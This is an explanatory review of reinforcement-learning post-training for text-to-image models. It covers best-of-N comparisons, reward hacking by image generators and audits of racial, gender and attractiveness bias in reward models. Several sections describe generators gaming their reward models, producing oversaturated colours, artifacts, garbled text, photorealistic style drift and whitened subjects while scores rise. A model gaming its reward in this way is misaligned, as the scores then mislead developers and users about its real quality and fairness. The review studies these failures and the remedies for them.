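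*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity. *Reward Score Matching* shows that Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and DDPO can all be written with one common loss. DiffusionNFT is closely related to this loss but doesn't fit it exactly. A redesign based on that analysis reached 0.97 on GenEval using an estimated fifth of the compute needed to train TempFlow-GRPO, a successor to Flow-GRPO.

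### How many ordinary samples is one trained sample worth?

A user who wants a correct image can also generate N images with the original model and keep the best one, a method known as best-of-N. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) asked how large N must be for the kept image to be correct as often as a single image from the Flow-GRPO model, and called that number the exchange rate. The November 2026 study used 398 new GenEval-style prompts. Of these, 258 asked for harder combinations of objects that the training detector recognizes, and 140 asked for everyday objects that it does not.

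A vision-language model picked the image. It answered yes or no to whether each image showed what the prompt asked for, and the program kept the one with the most confident yes. A vision-language model from a different family and an object detector that was not used in training then judged the chosen image, which counted as correct only if both passed it.

By this rule, a single image from the original model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, the best of 16 for 58.8%, and a single image from the trained model for 68.0%. Before rounding, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind the trained model, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 12.8. Bhatnagar had fixed this test in a written plan before generating any test image. Using 32 images raised the score only to 60.3%, because the picker often failed to select a correct image when there was one. According to the judges, 75.6% of the prompts had at least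 one correct image among the first 16, and a perfect picker would have matched the trained model with about 7.5 images.

Three people, none of them the author, then judged images without knowing which model had made them. In the first check, best-of-16 was correct for 70.4% of the prompts and the trained model for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap was 6.5 points in a second check on newly drawn images. When the detector alone scored the images from the first check, the trained model led by 10.8 points, but when the vision-language judge scored them, best-of-16 led by 0.5 points.

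The two automatic judges were biased in opposite directions, so a comparison that relies on only one of them could favour either method. The detector, which works like the training reward, marked 21% of the correct best-of-16 images as wrong, but only 10% of the correct images from the trained model. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 19% of the wrong images from the trained model. A similar model had already chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the mistakes in those images tended to be ones that such models overlook.

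The average gap also hides a large difference between kinds of prompt. This table gives the share of correct images from best-of-N minus the share for one trained image, in points, as judged by people:

| Who picks the original model's image | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, from 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Vision-language model, from 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
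| Larger vision-language model, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For prompts that don't mention position, choosing from a handful of the original model's images works as well as training it. For prompts with "left of" or "above", a person found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The last row may slightly overstate the original model's accuracy, because one person looked through its images in sequence until one seemed right, but that bias would shrink the 40-point gap, so it can't explain it.

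An experiment that switched models partway through denoising suggests why position stands out. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar let the trained model do the first 8 of the 40 steps and the original model do the rest, and 89% of the gain remained. In the opposite order, only 30% remained. The early steps fix a picture's layout, and the training seems to have changed mainly those steps.

Whether training saves compute overall also depends on how many images a service delivers. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image with the trained model. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code puts its training at about 2,000 GPU-hours, and Bhatnagar calculates that a service would need to handle about 267,000 prompts to save that much. With a newer method that needs only about 90 hours on faster GPUs, the number falls to about 36,000 prompts.

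### Sharpening and unlocking

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examines the same Flow-GRPO model one skill at a time. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 official prompts, before and after training, and computed how often at least one of k images was correct. They call a gain "sharpening" if the original model could already solve the prompts and training only made it succeed more often. They call it "unlocking" if the trained model solves prompts that the original model fails to solve even with many samples.

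For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, training made the model more reliable at what it could already do. The original model solved 347 of these 353 prompts at least once in 32 attempts, and a single image from the trained model succeeded as often as the best of 4 to 10 images from the original. For position, training enabled the model to solve prompts that the original rarely or never solved. The success rate per image rose from 16% to 94%, while even 128 images from the original model included a correct one for only 89% of the position prompts. The original model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of these prompts, and the trained model solved them 93% of the time. In the few images where the original model drew both requested objects for these 31 prompts, it arranged them correctly 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training. Attribute binding showed a mix of both effects.

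Over the whole benchmark, the original model needed 31 attempts to match one image from the trained model. That number doesn't fit any of the six skills individually, and it is far from Bhatnagar's 7.5. On the official prompts, the trained model succeeds 91% of the time. This is close to the original model's best result, 92% with 32 attempts, and near that ceiling each further point takes many more samples. Bhatnagar's prompts were harder for the trained model too, so the original model had a lower success rate to match. The number of attempts needed therefore depends on the prompts as much as on the training method.

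Zhang and Liu evaluated their results only with the detector used in the training reward, without human ratings. Their finding on position is credible mainly because Bhatnagar's human labellers found the same split on other prompts. Zhang and Liu's detector gave misleading results on some other prompts. It rejected all of the original model's pictures for "a purple bear" because the model drew a toy, which the detector labelled "teddy bear". A version trained without the KL penalty learned to draw the animal and passed the detector's check, but it also gave every picture the same pale background.

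Skills that training sharpens can also be improved without training. Using the detector to choose the best of eight images from the original model recovered 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position, and 41% of the gain on position. Revising the prompt can also help. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes a critique of an image and uses it to revise the prompt. On several benchmarks, this matched or beat fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

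Unlocking is harder to explain, because the model learns only from differences between the images in a group. If a prompt succeeds 16% of the time, about 2% of groups of 24 images contain no successes, but at a success rate of 1%, 79% of groups contain none. The reward gives no partial credit for position, so the model learns nothing about arrangement from these groups. Zhang and Liu propose that it learns from other prompts instead. All prompts share the same weights, so if the original model fails on many of them for one reason, such as ignoring "left of", successes on the easier ones would correct the fault for all.

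Bhatnagar's data also indicate that training did more than reweighting. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, a reward of 1 for correct images and 0 for wrong ones would multiply the odds of success by the same factor for every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the factor varied between prompts far more than chance would explain.

To see what a model learns first, Zhang and Liu trained one on position prompts alone and held out 20 object classes. After 26,000 images, training had helped about as much as one extra attempt would, and the model succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time on prompts that the original model had never solved. After 78,000 images, it succeeded on such prompts 45% of the time if both objects had appeared in training, but only 14% if neither had. Another 17,000 images changed little. This was a single run, with 13 prompts for the trained objects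 and 17 for the held-out ones, but it suggests that the model learned to place particular objects before it learned anything as general as the meaning of "left of".

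## Images that score well and look wrong: two experiments on reward hacking

A detector can confirm that an image shows the four giraffes a prompt asked for, even if one of them has five legs. Preference models are supposed to catch the flaws that such checks miss. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same image generator on several kinds of reward to compare how they go wrong.

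### The visual signature of each reward

The study's generator, Janus-Pro, is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model. It produces an image piece by piece in a fixed order, much as a language model produces text. Reward models score finished images from any generator, so the study is more direct evidence about the rewards than about diffusion training.

Hong and colleagues ran up to about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each of four rewards:

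- HPS, as a typical preference model.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

They tracked eight scores during training. The HPS run raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores, and its metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the detector and ORM scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, which measures visible flaws. Training on HPS and the detector together produced steadier but more moderate gains. PickScore and two general-purpose scorers did not rise consistently in any run.

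Under HPS, the images had vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that they looked unreal. Under the detector or ORM, the generator produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, probably because objects are easier to recognise without clutter. Combining HPS with the detector did not remove the oversaturated colours. Under all four rewards, the images also had structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

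Similar patterns appear in diffusion models. When Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, they saw recurring styles and colours under preference rewards, and missing or simplified backgrounds under GenEval. This is consistent with the pale backgrounds that Zhang and Liu found after GenEval training without a KL penalty.

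Some preference models may also encourage bare scenes. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue that an image's CLIP score falls when the image contains a lot that the prompt doesn't mention. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to generate images from plain prompts and from versions to which a language model had added detail. The images from the detailed prompts had a higher LAION aesthetic score (6.78 versus 6.56) but lower CLIP and ImageReward scores.

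Ba and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model with DRaFT on several rewards. PickScore raised the aesthetic score to 6.92 but distorted styles and colours, and GenEval's colour score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. HPSv2 mostly changed the tone of the images, and ImageReward changed very little. A reward's characteristic effect on images therefore seems to depend partly on the generator, and perhaps on how hard the trainer optimises.

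### Damaged images often score as well as clean ones

To test whether the rewards penalise structural faults at all, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one to be free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A reward earned one point for giving the clean image a higher score and half a point for a tie:

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
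|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward for this purpose. HPS did no better than guessing, within the error of such a small test, and the LAION predictor did worse. The detector got 58% because it gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher in 46 of 59 cases. Training on the detector therefore does little to push the generator toward artifacts or away from them.

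Hong and colleagues call the artifacts a universal form of reward hacking. For the small version of Janus-Pro, which has about 1 billion parameters, their data support only the weaker claim that training raised other scores and left the images about as implausible as before. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model judges whether images are plausible, the untrained generator scored 0.76 and the trained ones scored 0.76 to 0.78. On this measure, reward hacking would mean that plausibility fell as the training reward rose.

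### What ArtifactReward improved and what it cost

ArtifactReward is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question. Hong and colleagues began with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and about 200 labelled images. In each round, a program collected images that the current question had led the model to misjudge, and a language model analysed the errors and wrote new versions of the question. The program kept the versions that best separated clean images from damaged ones. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

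R = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. An image gets 0.9 if the model considers "no" nine times as likely as "yes".

The paper does not report keeping the 202 test pairs separate from the images used to optimise the question. If they overlap, 80% overstates the accuracy on new images. The training runs are better evidence. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and tested the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge, such as which food people traditionally eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o rated the images. The table gives the ratings without and then with ArtifactReward, for the small generator and for one with 7 billion parameters:

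| Training reward | Realism, small | Aesthetics, small | Realism, large | Aesthetics, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

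The large generator trained on HPS alone is the study's clearest case of reward hacking. Its aesthetic rating rose by 0.10, but its realism fell by 0.07 and its images matched their prompts slightly less well than the original model's.

ArtifactReward raised realism in every run. The aesthetic rating fell by 0.06 to 0.09 in the runs that included HPS, and changed little or rose in the others. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, some of the lost rating never reflected a real improvement. Even after the drop, the ratings were higher than the original model's.

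Results were more mixed on LMM4LMM, a benchmark that uses two fine-tuned models to judge how images look and how well they match their prompts. Most scores improved, but for the large generator trained on HPS and the detector, ArtifactReward slightly lowered the score for looks and left the total unchanged. No people rated the trained generators' images in any of these tests. The judges were all models that take images as input, like ArtifactReward, and may overlook the same faults it does.

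### More rewards, or different ones

Combining several rewards might cancel out their weaknesses if each has a different one. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arena-T2I Hard* by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. On 1,000 prompts, a Gemini model chose the trained model's image over the original model's only 38.2% of the time.

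They blame an aesthetic bias that the four rewards share and that summing them amplifies. A simpler explanation may be that the sum diluted the best reward with worse ones, since PickScore alone reached 52.2%, while HPSv3 and ImageReward each reached only about 33%.

A checklist-based reward worked better. For each prompt, a language model writes a list of yes/no questions, about 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for the generated image. The questions depend on one another. If the prompt asks for a red horse and the image has no horse, the question about its colour also counts as failed, so a red barn cannot earn the point. The reward is the share of questions answered "yes". A model trained on PickScore and the checklist together won 55.9% of human votes against the original model and 70.2% against the model trained on the four-reward sum.

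### Frontier models and two new exploits

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues extended this recipe to FLUX.2-dev, a flow-matching model with 32 billion parameters, which they trained with DiffusionNFT. For the preference reward they used either PickScore or a new model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where people compare images from different generators. When they trained on either reward model alone, the predicted preference kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell.

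Their Stage 1 added two checklists to the preference reward. One is the checklist of requested content from *Arena-T2I Hard*. The other covers things that should be absent because the prompt rules them out or leaves no room for them, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. This checklist applies only to prompts a language model classified as strict, about 3,100 of the 10,000 training prompts. The program puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them.

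Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the best Stage 1 model and found two recurring exploits. One was garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin when the prompt had asked for no text. The other was drift towards photorealism. When a prompt named the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX.2-dev kept the illustrated style, but the trained model made the scene look like a photograph.

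Stage 2 trains a new model with a detector for each exploit. The vision-language model that answers the checklists also detects the exploits. For text, it checks whether the image contains garbled writing or needless repetition. Style drift is harder to judge from a single image, so when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style, the vision-language model compares the image with one that the original FLUX.2-dev generated from the same prompt and picks the more photorealistic of the two.

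The detectors act as vetoes on the preference reward:

z_new = z − v · max( z, 0 )

Here z is the preference reward on the common scale, where 0 is average. The variable v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 if not. An attractive image with z = 1.5 and garbled text gets 0 for preference, while an unattractive one with z = −0.5 stays at −0.5. An image without an exploit gets no bonus for avoiding one.

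Stage 3 involves no further training. It averages the LoRA weight changes from Stages 1 and 2.

Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders. These are the trained models' win rates, where 50% means no improvement:

| Rewards | Arena preference model: Gemini | Arena preference model: GPT | PickScore: Gemini | PickScore: GPT |
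|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference and content checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Stage 1 | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| Stage 2, with detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Stage 3, average of both | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the detectors had no measurable effect on the overall win rate. The figures are also slightly inflated, because Ban and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts to pick the best of five checkpoints from each run. Most of Stage 1's advantage over the simpler recipe disappeared on 791 prompts from another source, where the preference reward with the content checklist reached 55.6%, Stages 1 and 2 both reached 56.3%, and Stage 3 reached 60.1%.

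People then compared the models in blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev was rated 1,133, the Stage 1 model 1,190 and the Stage 3 model 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of votes against the original. The 12-point gain from Stage 1 to Stage 3 is within the margin of error, and Ban and colleagues did not submit Stage 2 alone. The votes therefore show that the full training process improves on the original model, but not whether the detectors contribute. The votes may also favour models trained with the Arena preference model, because it was trained on earlier votes from the same site.

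Ban and colleagues also applied Stage 1 to Ideogram 4, another leading open model. Post-training could damage its ability to render text, so they added a reward for correct lettering. The model's Arena rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224. They saw no clear reward hacking in the result and didn't add detectors.

### Do added rewards remove exploits or move them?

The detectors changed which prompts the model failed on more than they changed the number of failures. With the Arena preference model, the Stage 1 model clearly lost to the original on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the Stage 2 model on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Stage 2 avoided 112 of Stage 1's losses and added 142 new ones. Some of this difference would probably appear between two runs of the same recipe, but Ban and colleagues ran each recipe only once.

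The text detector probably worked as intended, since clean text accounted for 9% of Stage 2's wins, compared with 3% of Stage 1's. There is no similar sign that style improved, since it was one of the categories where Stage 1 did particularly well. The study gives no before-and-after counts of garbled text or style drift, which would have settled the matter.

Sample images from the same study suggest how a reward can correct one fault and introduce another. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on preference and the content checklist added a solid wooden toy horse, perhaps because a solid horse makes a "yes" to a question about toys more likely. When Ban and colleagues applied the second checklist to every prompt to discourage such additions, the model also removed harmless detail, and one background became flat white.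 Restricting that checklist to strict prompts raised Gemini's win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena preference model, and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore.

Language models can exploit checklists in a similar way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a checklist with 90% of its weight on things an answer should contain. Training with it made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. The checklist-based judge preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the checklist preferred the original model on 78.4%.

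How a reward enters the total also matters. In one experiment, Ban and colleagues treated the exploit detectors as ordinary rewards, so the model gained points for passing them. The win rate, as judged by Gemini, fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena preference model. With PickScore it fell from 57.1% to 41.9%, which is worse than no training. The veto avoids this because passing a detector earns no points. Vetoes can still be too broad. Without the check that a detector was relevant to the prompt, the win rate was 55.9% with the Arena preference model but hardly changed with PickScore.

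ArtifactReward is the best evidence that adding a reward can remove a fault. Unlike the detectors, it is an ordinary positive reward, yet it improved realism when combined with each of the other rewards, at both model sizes. Hong and colleagues' combination of HPS and the detector differs because neither reward reliably distinguishes clean images from damaged ones. Combining them could balance colour against object accuracy, but it could not supply the missing information about artifacts.

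Liang and colleagues found that adding HPS to GenEval gave richer scenes and delayed reward hacking, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts if training went on long enough, so they still recommend stopping early. Combining rewards also slowed progress on each one. With their method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.976 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone, but 0.924 after the same number of iterations when trained with HPS and CLIP rewards as well.

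Training the preference model on more votes can help without adding another reward. Ban and colleagues repeated Stage 1 with versions of the Arena preference model trained on fewer votes. Gemini's win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set. This 10.5-point gain is much larger than any effect of the detectors.

Both remedies for specific faults began with people looking at generated images. Hong and colleagues labelled artifacts, and Ban and colleagues examined failures after Stage 1. Both studies then kept the resulting rewards fixed during training. Neither reports a second round of labelling on images from the newly trained models. This would show whether ArtifactReward still detects their faults, or whether the Stage 2 model has developed exploits that its two detectors don't cover.

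## Audits of reward models for social and aesthetic bias

Four audits from 2025 and 2026 looked for biases that affect who appears in an image, how attractive they are and which styles score well. Almost anyone would call a hand with six fingers a mistake, but a bias of this kind can't be seen in a single image. For example, nothing is wrong with one picture of a White doctor, and the problem is visible only when a generator draws every doctor as White.

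Bias can enter or grow at three points. The people who compare images may favour some subjects over others. The network that developers build the reward model from may already associate certain groups with certain words. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on the reward model's scores can then turn a slight bias into a strong one. A remedy that works at one point may do nothing at another.

### Raters favour attractive faces

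For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that AI had generated every face, though half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, all of them rated how attractive each face was.

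The analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whichever instruction they had received. The tendency was stronger for those who ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so the ranking may have influenced their ratings.

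The researchers tested whether reward models had learned the same preference by editing 100 portraits with a network that changed one of 40 attributes at a time, such as pale skin or a pointy nose. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how closely the score followed the strength of the edit. MPS is another model trained on human preferences.

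| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 are versions of CLIP further trained on human comparisons. Plain CLIP doesn't show the pattern, so the pattern probably came from those comparisons. The LAION predictor is a weaker control because it was fitted to human ratings, though Mannering and colleagues describe it as a model without human preference training. It doesn't show the bias either, so such ratings don't always produce it.

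ImageReward's smaller bias also suggests that the way developers collect judgements affects bias. The website that collected PickScore's data told users to click the image they personally preferred, and the instructions for HPS mentioned personal aesthetic appeal. ImageReward's raters had to consider agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and they rated each image separately before ranking them. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, ImageReward's scores no longer correlated with attractiveness, but the other preference models' scores still did.

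However, ImageReward is built on BLIP, a different image–text network, and the audit did not test plain BLIP, so the difference could come from BLIP itself. The experiment with people is better evidence about wording because it varied only the instruction.

Editing one attribute can change others or leave visible traces that affect the score. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real images. Its scores correlated with people's beauty ratings at 0.35, so editing faults can't be the whole explanation.

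The same preference could distort public leaderboards. In simulated contests based on the participants' rankings, attractive generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning about two votes in three. When the real faces were more attractive, though by a smaller margin, they finished 12 points ahead. The researchers chose these match-ups to demonstrate the risk, so the figures don't measure the distortion on any existing leaderboard. Still, the Arena votes that Ban and colleagues used to train and test their models may contain some of this bias.

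### Associations that CLIP already had

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, paired with prompts about occupations and character traits. HPS and ImageReward scored images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. This order held even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so an association between White people and flattering descriptions cannot explain it.

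VQAScore showed a different pattern, ranking images of White people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones. It scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the text.

Gender affected scores most when the prompt named a job. On average, 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were about occupations. Men scored higher for jobs that US labour statistics list as mostly male, and also for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. Women scored higher for many mostly female jobs, but not for mostly male ones. The gaps were smaller in a dataset whose images included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these showed the person's job more clearly.

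Plain CLIP was among the scorers with these gender gaps. It was trained on images and captions from the internet, without preference comparisons, so raters cannot be the only source of the gaps. Better instructions for raters would not remove an association that the network had before the rating began.

### Optimising the noise made varied subjects White

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when an algorithm pursues these scores. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise for one image. ReNO works with one-step generators, which turn noise directly into a finished image. It repeats the update

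z ← z + η · ∇_z [ K(z) + λ · R( G(z, c), c ) ]

where z is the starting noise, G is the generator, c is the prompt and R is the reward. The term K keeps the noise close to what the generator expects, η is the step size and λ is the weight of the reward. The experiments ran 100 updates per image.

Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that would produce people of different races and genders from prompts that mentioned neither, such as an Asian woman from a prompt for a photo of a doctor. They covered four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, then ran ReNO with each reward. A program labeled the person in each resulting image by comparing it with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

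According to these labels, optimising for HPS turned an average of 89.2% of the non-White subjects White across three generators. The average was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men.

Part of this shift could be drift. The researchers had searched hard for unusual starting noise, so almost any change might have returned the generator to its usual picture of a doctor. But when they ran ReNO in reverse, to lower the score, the subjects were much more likely to keep their original race, so the direction of the reward mattered. The comparison between rewards is less certain because ReNO's default settings weight each reward differently, and HPS may have had a larger effect than CLIP simply because of this difference.

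A separate test used prompts that named the person's gender, sometimes with a race or an everyday activity, such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". After optimisation for PickScore, an automatic classifier flagged more of the images as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The share flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The area of exposed skin also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore caused the largest increases of all the rewards.

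These results show which way a reward pushes an image, but not how far fine-tuning would move a generator. DRaFT and AlignProp use the same kind of reward gradient, so they should push the generator in a similar way, averaged over many prompts. A policy gradient could only change how often the generator draws each kind of person it already draws. Early stopping and a KL penalty would limit the change in either case.

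Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp on HPSv2.1, and those of a small generator of celebrity faces with one-step DRaFT on PickScore. Predicted attractiveness rose in both. They then compared 1,000 faces from the fine-tuned face generator with the faces it had produced from the same seeds before training. The faces had become younger and more female, and many non-White faces had become White. The push towards White subjects can therefore also occur when the weights are trained, although this generator drew only faces and took no prompts.

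### From human votes to tuned videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias from human comparisons to reward models to video generators. For 42 activities, such as baking, driving and reading, they looked for comparisons in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. They then generated images of men and women doing the same activities and checked which ones the reward models scored higher when the prompt said only "person". Finally, they fine-tuned a video generator by reward backpropagation and counted who appeared in its videos. Three vision-language models labelled the people, and their gender labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

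| Stage | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities where raters favoured one gender | Men in 18 of 26 | Data not released | Women in 11 of 18 |
| Reward for men minus reward for women (CLIP: −0.07) | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Men in the tuned model's videos (90% before tuning) | 96% | 61% | 69% |
| White people in the tuned model's videos (89% before tuning) | 87% | 93% | 88% |

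The rewards are in standard deviations, and the last two rows are shares calculated from the published bias scores. The gender results for HPSv2.0 follow the expected chain. Raters favoured men, the reward model scored men higher, and tuning an already male-dominated generator further increased the share of men in its images.

The other two reward models, PickScore and HPSv2.1, don't fit this account as well. Raters favored women in 11 of 18 cases in PickScore's data, but this may be chance, since a fair coin would land heads at least that often about a quarter of the time. Tuning on either model greatly reduced the share of men, even though neither differed significantly from CLIP in its average gender preference.

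Cai and colleagues attribute this to the two models' slight preference for women. They may be right, because strong optimisation can magnify a small difference in reward. They did not test tuning on plain CLIP, which has nearly the same preference and would have helped to check this explanation. Attractiveness may also be involved, since the same two reward models made faces more female in experiments by Mannering and colleagues.

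In two further results, the size of a reward model's bias did not predict the outcome of tuning. Cai and colleagues trained a reward model to favour women strongly, with a score difference of −0.74. Tuning on it reduced the share of men to 65%, a smaller change than HPSv2.1 had produced with a difference of only −0.10. They also examined T2V-Turbo-V1, an existing video generator tuned on HPSv2.1 and two video-based rewards. Its share of men was about 92%, up from 88% in its base model. The other rewards and the training method evidently matter as well.

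Ethnic bias is harder to trace. White people accounted for 43% of the ethnicity labels in HPSv2.0's comparison data and 40% in PickScore's. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a preference among raters, but raters who ignored ethnicity would produce the same figures if White people appeared in the same shares of all the images on offer. The HPSv2.0 reward model gave images of White people slightly lower scores than average, so it did not pass on any such preference.

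For the videos, Cai and colleagues report each group's share minus an equal share, which they define as one seventh because they use seven groups. That definition would give some groups negative shares. The numbers add up only if the equal share is based on the groups that appeared, so the table assumes this. On that reading, White people's share rose from 89% to 93% under HPSv2.1, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for them. The paper's separate diversity index did not change significantly under any of the three rewards.

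HPS pushed strongly towards White subjects in the ReNO test but had little effect on ethnicity in the videos. The video generator had less room to shift further in that direction, because 89% of its subjects were White before tuning. The two audits also scored different images and used different prompts, so the tests, rather than the reward model, may explain the different results.

Tuning on HPSv2.0 also made the portrayals more consistent, raising the share of videos that kept the same apparent gender in every sampled frame from 88.5% to 98.3%. This is a technical improvement, but it removes most of the changes between frames that might have alerted a viewer to a stereotyped default.

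### When the user asks for an unattractive image

An attractive face is a reasonable default when the user has no other wish, but optimizing for HPSv2.1 can produce one even when the prompt asks for the opposite. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", for which the generator PixArt-α had been producing suitable images. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, although the images no longer matched the prompt.

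*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem with training generators towards one universal taste. Artists may want blur, clashing colours or a gloomy mood, but reward models penalise these even when the prompt requests them. To test this, Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add two to four features that aesthetic guidelines treat as bad. They generated an image from each version of the caption, then checked which image each scorer rated higher for the altered prompt. A large vision-language model, which agreed well with human judges, supplied the correct answers.

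| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, did best, so these prompts are not too difficult for networks of this kind. The published scores imply that the unconventional image was correct in at least nine out of ten pairs, so a scorer that always chose it would also have done well. The test is good at detecting a penalty for unconventional images, but it is less good at showing whether a scorer recognises when someone wants one.

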